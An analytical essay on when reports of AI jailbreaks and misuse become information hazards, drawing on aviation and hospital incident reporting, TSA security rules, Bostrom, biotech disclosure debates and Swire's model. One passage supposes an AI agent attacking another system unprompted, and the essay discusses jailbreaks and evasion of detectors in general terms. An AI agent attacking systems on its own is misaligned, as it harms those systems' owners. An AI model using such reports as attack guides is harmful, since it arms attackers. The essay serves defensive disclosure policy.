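# Information hazards in reporting deliberate misuse and jailbreaks of AI systems

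## How misuse reports differ from error reports

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Reports of how people misuse AI systems can create this risk. When somebody gets a chatbot to help with a fraud or a cyberattack, the developer needs to know how it happened, and so do rival developers whose models may have the same weakness. Governments and researchers want to know too. But a report detailed enough to help them may also enable a reader to repeat the attack.

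People who want incident reporting for AI often look first to aviation. In 2023 Shrishak proposed a system for reporting AI near misses, modeled on aviation's. It would be voluntary and confidential, with limited immunity from fines and very little paperwork. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote that proposal among many others in *Incident reporting for AI safety*, and add a warning that sharing active misuse threats before a fix exists is dangerous. They describe their post as quick work by non-experts, but the warning still matters because the aviation model doesn't account for this danger.

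### Confidential reporting in aviation and hospitals

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines' pilots. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976.

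NASA collects aviation safety reports because pilots have good reason not to confess to the FAA, which can fine them and suspend their certificates. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone may send NASA a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and passengers. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, normally without keeping a copy, then deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them for enforcement.

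The FAA may still learn of a violation from some other source. In that case it can record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed a report within ten days.

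NASA then shares the lessons as widely as it can. It has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts to organisations able to fix a problem. It also keeps a public database of de-identified reports and publishes a monthly newsletter, which gets over 1.5 million reads a year. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of reports reach the database. All these figures measure activity, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

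American hospitals have a comparable arrangement that is less public and governed by more law. Hospitals and other providers collect accounts of things that went wrong and share them with patient safety organisations, expert bodies listed by the federal health department. These bodies analyse the events and return feedback and recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008). The U.S. Code makes the material they work on privileged, so a litigant or a disciplinary board generally cannot subpoena it. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it without permission risks a civil penalty.

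Staff at hospitals for US military veterans must report "close calls" as well as actual injuries, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Glossary of Patient Safety Terms*, archived in 2020. A team may then carry out a root cause analysis, asking why the event happened and why each cause arose, until it finds something the hospital can change. If the team finds that a nurse made an error, it goes on to ask why, such as whether the written procedure left out a step or the nurse was working from memory because nobody had mentioned the checklist.

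Error reporting in aviation and medicine assumes that readers want to avoid the mistakes described. Pilots who learn about the misunderstood clearance at Dulles want to avoid flying into the mountain, and nurses who read about two drugs with similar labels want to avoid confusing them. Each extra reader may avoid the mistake, and strangers can safely read the full account. The sensitive part of an error report is the identity of the people in it, so removing names makes it much easier to publish. The FAA's circular has detailed rules for deleting identities but none for withholding the description of what somebody did.

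### Where these fields put deliberate acts

That assumption fails when a reader might want the event to happen again. Aviation and medicine have always had some such events, and their rules treat these events separately, though mostly for a different reason.

NASA screens each report on arrival. If a report contains information about a crime, NASA promptly sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names still attached. NASA gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples, and asks people not to submit such reports. Under the program's regulation, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* in the Code of Federal Regulations, accidents and criminal offences are "wholly excluded from the Program". Accidents are excluded because another agency investigates them, so one cannot infer from an exclusion whether a reader could copy the event.

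Knowingly skipping a required check to save time falls between an honest mistake and a crime. If a pilot reports doing this, NASA still removes the pilot's name, and the FAA still cannot use the report against the pilot. But if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it will not waive the penalty, because the act was deliberate.

The British psychologist James Reason made similar distinctions in *Human Error* (1990), a founding text of modern safety research. In an error, an action does not go as planned, or the plan was wrong for the goal. In a violation, the person deliberately departs from a practice that keeps the system safe but does not intend any damage, as when a mechanic skips an inspection step because everyone on the shift skips it. In sabotage, the person also intends the damage. Reason left sabotage largely aside, since it plays no part in most accidents. The FAA's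 protections weaken in roughly the order of his categories, although the match is loose because a crime such as drug smuggling need not involve any intent to damage the aircraft.

Hospitals draw the line in nearly the same place. Under the VA glossary, "intentional unsafe acts" include crimes, purposefully unsafe acts, patient abuse, and acts related to a provider's alcohol or drug use, and all of these go to administrative investigation. Older screening questions from the VA National Center for Patient Safety describe such situations as outside the safety programme. Ordinary rule-breaking stays within the programme, and investigators must look for the cause of each violation, such as a local habit that managers have tolerated. Patient suicides also stay within it, even though the harm is intended.

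The trade article *Root cause analysis is not enough* reports the US National Patient Safety Foundation's position that even when an event is excluded as "blameworthy" and other authorities take the lead, the hospital may still study it for safety lessons.

These exclusions determine who deserves protection and who investigates. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine US industries and found that systems rarely try to serve both learning and accountability, because a person who expects a fine will not volunteer a report. Sending criminal cases to another channel protects the learning system from that conflict, but a copycat might still get the same details from a court file.

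### Sensitive Security Information

US transport has separate rules for that reader. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) covers information that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for airport screening, judges would be "detrimental to the security of transportation" if disclosed. People outside government handle this information every day, and it is not classified in the military sense.

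The list includes vulnerability assessments, threat information, the detailed workings of security measures, screeners' test scores, and details of any inspection or investigation that could reveal a weakness. Only "covered persons" with a need to know, such as airport operators, airlines and their contractors, may see this material. They must mark every page and lock the material away when they are not using it. They must tell the government if they learn of a leak, and TSA can require a background check before it grants access.

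Some of these restrictions are temporary. After investigating a violation itself, TSA withholds the airport's name and the description of the violation for 12 months, then releases them. It never releases the gate or other specific location where the event occurred. During the 12 months, it may publish an airline's total number of violations, but not an airport's. Officials may also lift the restriction on a record, in writing, once disclosure would no longer cause the harm that justified the restriction.

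The aviation industry therefore publishes accounts of misread clearances in a newsletter open to any subscriber, but restricts the details of weak checkpoints. The restriction depends on what a hostile reader could do with the information, not on whether anyone meant harm. TSA restricts vulnerability assessments, even though they may describe no event at all, and records of screeners missing test weapons, even though those misses are honest errors of the kind Reason studied.

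This is a closer precedent for AI misuse reports than the confidential reporting system, but it is limited because TSA deals mainly with organisations that it already regulates and can check. Almost anybody with an internet connection can find a weakness in a public chatbot, and the people who need to hear about it may work for a dozen companies in several countries.

### Terms for AI systems

The vocabulary for AI events is still unsettled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form, defines the first four terms below. The other four have working definitions.

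| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour of an AI system that allow the violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (the usual word among safety engineers) |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (the usual word among security professionals) |
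| Misuse incident | An event in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm or to attempt it |
| Safeguard | A measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, a classifier that screens its inputs and outputs, or monitoring of its users |
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards |
| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests |

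"Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition here and differ only in who uses them. The meaning of "incident" is less settled. Wei and Heim include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Longpre and colleagues require an actual result, but they count a policy violation as one. By this definition, a person who gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer and then deletes it has arguably caused an incident, since the answer broke the developer's policy. Yet Longpre and colleagues also ask on their form whether the flaw has already caused "an incident of harm", and in this case it has not.

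The form also includes a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw in the future. This is the more useful question for deciding how widely to share a report.

### Four cases

Suppose that a student asks a chemistry question for homework, and the model's answer includes information its developer meant it to withhold. This exposes a flaw in the model, but it isn't a misuse incident, because the student wanted no harm. In Reason's terms, nobody committed a violation. Most reports of accidental harm, such as bad medical advice, are no use to an attacker. This one might be, if it quotes the question word for word and the question still works, because the student has accidentally found a jailbreak.

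A researcher who probes a model in good faith is looking for a flaw that security professionals would call a vulnerability. If she finds one, there is no misuse incident and perhaps no victim, but her report is likely to be the easiest kind to copy. Developers need to reproduce a flaw to fix it, so a good report sets out the steps and shows that they work. If the jailbreak is universal, a reader can use the same steps for purposes the researcher never tested. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks end up on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly", partly because the proper channel is hard to find.

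A successful crime is a clear case of misuse, but reports of these crimes vary a good deal in how much they reveal. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million financial scam in which general-purpose AI played a part. Describing a scam's approach, false identity and request for money can put potential victims on guard. Some readers could copy the scheme, but they would still need the skill and nerve to carry it out. If the criminal used a jailbreak and the report includes it, readers also get a working tool.

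Deliberate misuse also changes who can be expected to report. In aviation, the person who made the mistake usually knows most about it, and the waiver gives that person a reason to write to NASA. A successful fraudster has no such reason, and no sensible regulator would offer him immunity in exchange for a report. The report has to come from a victim, the police, or a developer reading its own logs. Confidentiality still helps these reporters, but it does not persuade the person who knows how the attack worked to come forward.

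In the last case, an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer by itself) attacks another system although nobody told it to. If the agent breaks in, the event is an incident but not a misuse incident, which by definition requires a person who means harm. It does not have to involve a jailbreak, and Reason's categories do not clearly apply because they rest on human intention. The report can be as dangerous as any other account of a break-in. If it records which weakness the agent found and what it did next, a human attacker can repeat the attack until the weakness is fixed, or give the report to another agent as instructions.

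## When true information is dangerous to publish

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined information hazards as risks from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination" of true information that could cause or enable harm. He left out false information, which also does plenty of harm, because many of the ways it does so are obvious.

Even a confidential incident report creates some risk if an outsider could steal it or an employee could leak it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so their reporting form, FLARE-AI, does not centrally store the reports people write with it.

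Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is very broad. He lists more than thirty kinds, including the risk of learning the score of a football match before you watch it. Misuse reports mainly raise what he calls an enemy hazard, in which someone who wants to do harm learns something that makes them better able to do it.

### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom also sorts hazards by the form in which the information is conveyed, and four of these forms are relevant to incident reports. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write letters asking for donations to a fake charity, and the developer later publishes a report. The example sentences below are invented.

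| Type | What a reader gains | A sentence that would carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | The working details | "He typed the following message into the chatbot", and then the message |
| Idea hazard | The knowledge that it can be done | "The chatbot's letters fooled people who give to charity every month" |
| Attention hazard | A hint about which known idea deserves effort | "Of the six chatbots he tried, only one agreed, and the letters cost him $40" |
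| Template hazard | An example to follow | "He wrote letters in the evenings while a partner answered the replies" |

Bostrom's examples of data hazards are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail. A capable team that hears the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and proof that somebody has succeeded makes others more likely to try. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* applies this reasoning to people who find gaps in the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Demonstrating that a gap could produce a biological threat, rather than only describing it in theory, may add to the hazard.

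Attention hazards are easier to overlook. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to work out which are worth pursuing. Anyone who narrows that search helps the attacker, even with facts that are already in print. Bostrom adds that the better defenders get at identifying their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. This is a difficulty for incident reporting because its purpose is to identify weaknesses.

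Template hazards work through imitation. Bostrom's examples are firms that copy how a rival organises its work, and people who pick up the habits of those around them, sometimes without noticing. In a misuse report, the template would be how the offender went about the crime. AI researchers also use "template" for a reusable prompt with a gap for the harmful request, which in Bostrom's terms is a data hazard.

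### What is left after redaction

Cutting the prompt, the obvious precaution, removes the data hazard but leaves the other three. A reader of the charity report would still know that the fraud works, which of six chatbots to use and how much to budget. He would have to find the wording himself, which might take only an afternoon or be very difficult.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, against a set of known jailbreaks. They withhold the prompts, the reusable templates, the procedures for making them, the code and the detailed settings, and keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. But they publish which families of attack succeeded most often, which harmful subjects had the largest increase in unsafe answers, and which size of model was more vulnerable.

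MLCommons collected these attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a reader could probably find many of them elsewhere. The ranking would be harder to find, and it is the part that helps an attacker choose what to try. It is a fairly weak hint because it covers broad categories and only a few models, and the benchmark could not exist without it. A report naming one commercial model, one task and one price would be a much stronger hint, even if every prompt were blacked out.

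### Other reasons to withhold

Part of the secrecy around the benchmark is meant to stop developers from tuning their models to pass the test, which they could do if they knew the exact attacks. People also withhold parts of incident reports for several reasons that have little to do with attackers. It helps to distinguish these reasons from information hazards because the remedies differ.

*Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) distinguishes information that violates the rights of particular people from "dangerous information", such as expert knowledge of poisons or bombs. A fraud victim's bank details belong in the first group, and deleting them from a report protects the victim. If the report also contains a working jailbreak, readers can still use it after every name has been deleted.

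Incident reports can expose trade secrets to competitors. An operator may have to log a great deal to reconstruct an incident, including confidential material that the report does not need. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with reporting incidents that involve AI agents, describes how somebody could attack a company that is legally obliged to report incidents, purely to get confidential information into the report. Competitors might also combine a report with public statistics to infer what happened at a rival firm. The remedy is for operators to keep full logs but disclose much less than they contain.

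Disclosing a failure can embarrass a developer without helping attackers. For example, a developer may lose customers if it reveals afterwards that a safeguard was switched off for six weeks before anyone noticed. There is a reasonable argument for keeping staff discussions of such a failure confidential, though it doesn't justify hiding the failure itself. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the committee decided to publish detailed transcripts.

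Bostrom counts intellectual property and embarrassment as information hazards because true information can harm a company in these ways. This broad definition is unhelpful in misuse reports, because a developer could accurately call its own bad publicity an information hazard and readers would assume it was referring to attackers.

### Material that is illegal to possess

Some evidence is illegal to possess, and the main case in AI reporting is child sexual abuse material, real or generated. In many places, possessing it is a strict-liability offence, which a person can commit without bad intent, so a researcher who saves an image as proof that a model produced it may be breaking the law. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that few gave guidance on this.

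Reporters using the researchers' form must first say whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form blocks the submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Child-safety organisations that the researchers consulted had recommended splitting the report in two. The prompts and images would go to a body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US, while a sanitised report without them would go through FLARE-AI. Some experts wanted to remove or limit free text in the sanitised report, since a detailed description could itself count as distributing illegal content. The reporter would tick boxes to identify the model and flag the risk.

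The danger of an information hazard depends on what a reader might do with the information, so a developer can usually receive a jailbreak in confidence. This does not work for illegal images, because the developer's safety team may have no more right to possess them than anyone else. The two problems can also overlap. A written method for getting a model to produce such images would be a very serious information hazard even if it contained no images.

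### Lessons from biotechnology

Biologists have argued about dangerous information for longer than AI developers have. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) reject the usual picture of a single scale from openness to secrecy. Biological findings do not divide neatly into safe and dangerous, and how dangerous a finding is depends partly on who might misuse it. For example, even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software.

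A jailbreak used for fraud resembles the banking flaw, since the offender needs little besides a computer. A jailbreak that yields advice on biological weapons resembles it less, because the reader still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Two reports with equally detailed prompts can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

The number and skill of the likely attackers matter too. Lewis and colleagues argue that one can share easily discovered information if the attackers are few and highly skilled, because they probably have it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, since plenty of them would never have made it themselves. Public chatbots have very many users, most of them not experts, so the second situation seems more common for jailbreaks.

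Lewis and colleagues also show how openness and secrecy can each cause harm. American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a bioterror programme. This is almost purely an attention hazard, because expressing a worry reveals no method.

Their example of secrecy going wrong is a type of botulinum toxin reported in 2013. The researchers believed that existing antitoxins would not neutralise it, so they withheld the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. This severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. It also made the researchers' mistakes harder to correct. When other laboratories eventually received the organism, they contradicted the original findings both on how unusual the toxin was and on whether antitoxins worked against it. A developer that tells nobody how a jailbreak works runs the same risk, since no outsider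 can check how serious the jailbreak is.

Lewis and colleagues recommend predicting which work will produce hazardous information, asking how much it would help good and bad actors (a weighing that is difficult in its own right), and disclosing it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. They offer some tests of how hazardous a piece of information is:

- It should add significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available information already provides.
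- If an attack needs several pieces of information, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous.
- Information is more hazardous if it can replace something else that attackers lack, such as money or skill.
- The hazard can change, for instance when a necessary technique is about to become much cheaper.

Information hazards are harder to predict for incident reports than for experiments, because the developer doesn't plan the incident. But it can still design the report form and decide in advance which fields to restrict. This is worth doing because a public dispute about whether to release information draws attention to it, as Lewis and colleagues point out, and reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear.

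### The objection that the label can excuse any secrecy

An outsider cannot easily check a claim that information is too dangerous to release, because checking it means seeing the information. The person making the claim may also have other reasons to keep it secret. Bostrom concedes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, a critic of military secrecy, on insiders who gain status and power from access to secrets and then naturally see publication as a threat to national security.

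Another reason to resist exceptions, according to Bostrom, is that norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and each convenient exception makes the next one easier to excuse. He calls this risk a norm hazard, which is a type of information hazard. It may be the strongest argument for uncompromising openness.

Computer security offers some support for openness. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that the security community has overwhelmingly backed research on tools that criminals also use, such as encrypted messaging. The same functions protect dissidents and journalists, and nobody can reduce the harms from these tools without studying them. The paper describes the parallel with AI misuse as limited, and it is even more limited for incident reports. Encryption protects the people who use it, but the public probably has no legitimate use for the exact wording of a jailbreak,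 though researchers and rival developers may need it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that researchers must sometimes withhold information, but warns that the exception could become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes that a committee decide each case, with at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and an outside expert. The committee would document its decision so that others could contest it. Where the expertise is proprietary, a company's own safety team could replace the outside expert, although some classes of claim would still require a named external reviewer. This leeway seems generous, because commercial motives for secrecy are strongest in proprietary work.

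A developer that withholds details as an information hazard could state which type of hazard it is worried about and which part of the report poses it. A trusted reviewer can check a specific claim such as "We removed the prompt because it still works on other models", but not "We cannot comment because of information hazards". Transluce, an AI research lab, has an information-hazard exception in its disclosure policy, which raises the same question of whether a reviewer could check the lab's reason for withholding information.

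### Three hard cases

Repeating a technique that is already on social media can still be dangerous because, as Bostrom points out, further discussion makes an idea more prominent. An official report may also confirm that the technique works, which the original post did not. But clumsy suppression can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, became a bestseller when the British government tried to ban it.

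*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate AI search engines, publishes its measurements but withholds its templates for generating content. The researchers admit that malicious readers could use the measurements, especially those that identify high-value targets, but they publish them partly because firms already sell related services. This seems a sensible model for reporting on publicly known jailbreaks, since a report can discuss the problem without supplying a link or a tidied-up copy.

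Organisations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that it was critical to know whether a technique was public when deciding what to handle first, yet only two of the twelve systems surveyed included a question about it. Whether a technique is public is separate from how easily an attacker could find it, which some severity scales score.

A correct report of a failed attack is often harmless. It doesn't prove that the attack can succeed, so the idea hazard is smaller. But if it includes the prompt, somebody can try the prompt on another model, and early research cited by Maple and colleagues found that some adversarial prompts transfer between models. Explaining why the attack failed may be worse, because attackers can learn what to change. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives a related warning that attackers who understand a reporting scheme may design attacks that don't show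 up in its reports. Even when reporting a successful defense, describing the signal that gave the attacker away reveals much more than writing "We blocked the attempt and closed the account."

Finally, announcing a fix can reveal the attack it blocks. If a developer says that its model now refuses requests written in a certain way, a reader can work backwards to an attack the developer never described. Lewis and colleagues describe the same kind of inference in biology, where knowing how a common drug works could help someone make a pathogen resistant to it. They suggest that scientists could sometimes avoid pointing out a misuse that readers might infer from a discovery, but warn that withholding this has drawbacks and may not work for long.

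An attack inferred from a fix is useful only against models that lack the fix. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and has replaced every copy, the vulnerable version no longer exists, though other companies' models may still have the weakness. With an open-weight model, old copies stay on other people's computers, where the developer cannot update them. Announcing the fix lets the owners know they should upgrade, but it also shows everyone else what to try on copies that haven't been upgraded.

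## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

A report can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing, if it helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

### The argument for withholding

The case for withholding the details of a jailbreak has four premises:

1. Some readers of a published report will be malicious.
2. They do not already have the details.
3. They are able to use them.
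4. Defenders gain less from publication than these readers do.

If all four are true, publication makes people less safe. But each of them is open to challenge.

A public report probably has some malicious readers, but there might be very few. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a publication helps attackers only if they read and understand it, which depends partly on where it appears and how it is written. Few fraudsters, for example, read the annexes of a regulator's report. Having few malicious readers seems to offer little protection when a report describes a jailbreak, though, because one reader can copy the useful paragraph to a forum.

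The objection that attackers already have the details dates back to at least 1853. *No Security Through Obscurity* quotes a reply from that year to fears that publications about locks would teach people to pick them: rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Attackers can discover a jailbreak themselves or get it from each other, but it is hard to know how often they do. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, compares the flow of security information to three markets: a public one, a restricted one for approved organisations, and an underground one whose quality outsiders can't easily judge. Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, observed that people notice when somebody steals their chair, but may not notice when somebody hacks their computer. Similarly, a developer may not notice that people have been using a jailbreak for months, so the absence of observed misuse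 is poor evidence that attackers don't have it.

A finder might also argue that somebody else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this aside and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise each of ten researchers could justify publishing by pointing to the other nine.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. This is their reply to another objection, that anybody skilled enough to use the details could have found them without help. The size of the zone depends on what the report contains. A jailbreak prompt that works as written makes the zone very large, because anybody who can paste text can use the prompt. A general description makes the zone smaller, because the reader has to rebuild the technique.

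The last premise, that defenders gain less, goes against the usual view in computer security, which is that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorses the usual view in a post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The post also quotes the US government's position that responsibly disclosing a new vulnerability is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases.

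The government's presumption covers software vulnerabilities, for which "responsible" disclosure normally means telling the software's maker first and the public later. It therefore strongly supports telling whoever can fix a flaw, but gives less guidance on how soon everyone else should know. Anthropic makes its own exception by trying to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, partly because attackers sometimes work out an exploit from a public report or a patch.

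People who want to withhold a jailbreak from the public rarely object to telling the developer. If a private report is enough to get the flaw fixed, the fix isn't a benefit of publication. To help defenders, publication has to add something more, such as pressure on a slow developer, a warning to other companies with the same weakness, or ideas from outside experts.

### Swire's model

Programmers say "there is no security through obscurity", but a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Peter Swire (2004), a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when each slogan is right.

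His model classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. A disclosure helps attackers mainly by tipping them off to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It helps defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. This gives four cases, shown here with invented examples from AI.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
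|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a well-known jailbreak that every developer has already fixed | Open source: a jailbreak that attackers are trading but developers have not seen |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the exact signals that make a developer close an account | Information sharing: a new jailbreak that works on several companies' models |

The programmers' slogan, "there is no security through obscurity," fits the open-source case, and the wartime slogan, "loose lips sink ships," fits the military one. Swire wrote in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* that both are often wrong. Neither fits a new jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The other companies badly need to know about it, but attackers would benefit from knowing too, which is a reason to tell the companies and not the public.

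Swire thought secrecy was less useful for computers than for military bases because people attacking a computer can try again. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), gives the example of a house defended by a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but then his friends learn to walk around it. The owner can dig more pits, or move them between attacks so that old knowledge is useless. But a burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there.

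Attackers can easily probe a firewall, a piece of mass-market software or a public chatbot many times and tell each other what they learn. Keeping a particular jailbreak secret therefore protects a developer only until an attacker finds it and shares it. Secrecy about monitoring can stay useful for longer, provided that the developer doesn't reveal what it saw each time it closes an account.

The analogy is imperfect because Swire's pit is a hidden defense, whereas a jailbreak report describes an attack that already works. But repeated probing makes secrecy less effective in both cases. The easier it is to keep probing a model, the sooner someone else will find the jailbreak, and the less protection there is in keeping the report secret.

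Swire concluded that disclosure tends to help attackers more in a military setting, where commanders know who the defenders are and can order them to improve their defenses. It tends to help defenders more when there are many outside users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or make them act. A chatbot on its developer's own servers resembles the military setting in that one company can fix every copy. People who run an open-weight model are much more like the outside users. This seems to favour publishing flaws in open-weight models, but only if the report tells those users how they can respond.

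The model uses high and low rankings rather than numbers. Shostack objected that estimating how much attackers learn from each attack is harder than Swire allowed, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make.

Self-interest can also distort the estimate. In a 2001 draft, Swire predicts that companies with monopoly power, and government agencies that face no market test, will hide more information than is good for society. In later work on disclosure, he adds that competition sometimes favours openness, for instance when an open standard wins customers.

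### Why Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to differ

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them pointed out that researchers in computer security often delay publication by only about a month.

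Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, thought both sides were importing conclusions along with the vocabulary. Like Swire, they compare what attackers gain with what defenders gain, but they break each down further. For attackers, the main questions are whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The same questions apply to defenders, along with three more:

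- How many additional people will work on a solution because of the disclosure?
- Is there an effective solution, or is the weakness fundamental to the system?
- How difficult and expensive is it to get the solution to everybody who needs it?

For software vulnerabilities, the answers to these questions favor publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a reasonable chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publication helps them less.

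Publishing a flaw helps defenders less when they can't fix it quickly, as with mechanical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He said there was no simple or completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the normal practice in computer security, where software can often be updated overnight.

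Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be more like the locks, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone. The vulnerability was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch or would particularly want to change.

Better detection doesn't fully solve the problem. Attackers with access to a detector can use it to improve their attacks. Grover's developers ran the fake news articles it wrote through a detector and found that the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Detecting fake voices might also require monitoring everyone's calls, with many false alarms.

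They tentatively conclude that publication will worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security. They consider only security, so a publication that helps attackers overall could still be worthwhile because it advances science or lets outsiders hold a laboratory to account.

They were writing about AI research, such as new models and code, before public chatbots were common. A jailbreak report describes a flaw in one or more existing models, which makes it more like a software vulnerability than their argument suggests. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a new classifier for all users at once, just as a website owner can change a page. But this fix may be much less complete than a software patch. In its post, Anthropic allows that some jailbreaks could exploit a fundamental capability and take a long time to fix.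 For those, and for open-weight models, the comparison with locks seems closer.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people want to use a jailbreak, and a share *k* of them already has it. If the finder reports it privately, the developer fixes it in 10 days. If the finder publishes it, all 100 people have it at once, but the developer hurries and fixes it in 4 days.

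One can measure exposure in attacker-days, where one attacker-day is one person having a working jailbreak for one day.

- Private report: 100*k* attackers × 10 days = 1,000*k* attacker-days
- Publication: 100 attackers × 4 days = 400 attacker-days

Publication is better only when 1,000*k* is more than 400, so *k* must exceed 0.4.

| Share who already have the jailbreak | Exposure after a private report | Exposure after publication |
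|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 400 |
| 40% | 400 | 400 |
| 80% | 800 | 400 |

The threshold is the repair time after publication divided by the repair time after a private report, so it doesn't depend on the total number of attackers. If publication only cut the repair time from 10 days to 8, *k* would have to exceed 0.8. There is therefore much less reason to publish early when a developer responds quickly to private reports, while the case for publication is very strong when a developer ignores them for a year.

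Now suppose nobody can fix the flaw, as with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Over any 30 days, exposure is 3,000*k* attacker-days after a private report and 3,000 after publication. Publication therefore adds 3,000 × (1 − *k*) attacker-days, which is zero if every attacker already has the jailbreak (*k* = 1) and positive otherwise.

Publication can still help if it prompts other defenses. Companies that build products on the model might add their own filters, or banks might warn customers about a new kind of fraud. If these measures stop a share *b* of the attackers, exposure after publication falls to 3,000 × (1 − *b*), and publication is better when *b* is greater than 1 − *k*. If 70% of attackers already have the jailbreak, the new defenses must stop more than 30% of all attackers. This assumes a private warning would not have prompted the same measures,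 which is most plausible when nobody has a list of who is running the model.

The example leaves out a good deal:

- *Rediscovery.* More attackers may find the jailbreak while the developer is working on a fix. If *k* rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 over the 10 days, its average is 0.4 and the two options come out equal.
- *Differences between attackers.* The people who already have the jailbreak are probably the more skilled ones, so each of their days may do more harm than a newcomer's.
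- *Actual attacks.* An attacker-day is an opportunity, and some people who read about a jailbreak will never use it.
- *Other models.* If the jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, a private report to one developer leaves the competitor's users exposed, while publication exposes them to more attackers until the competitor fixes it too.
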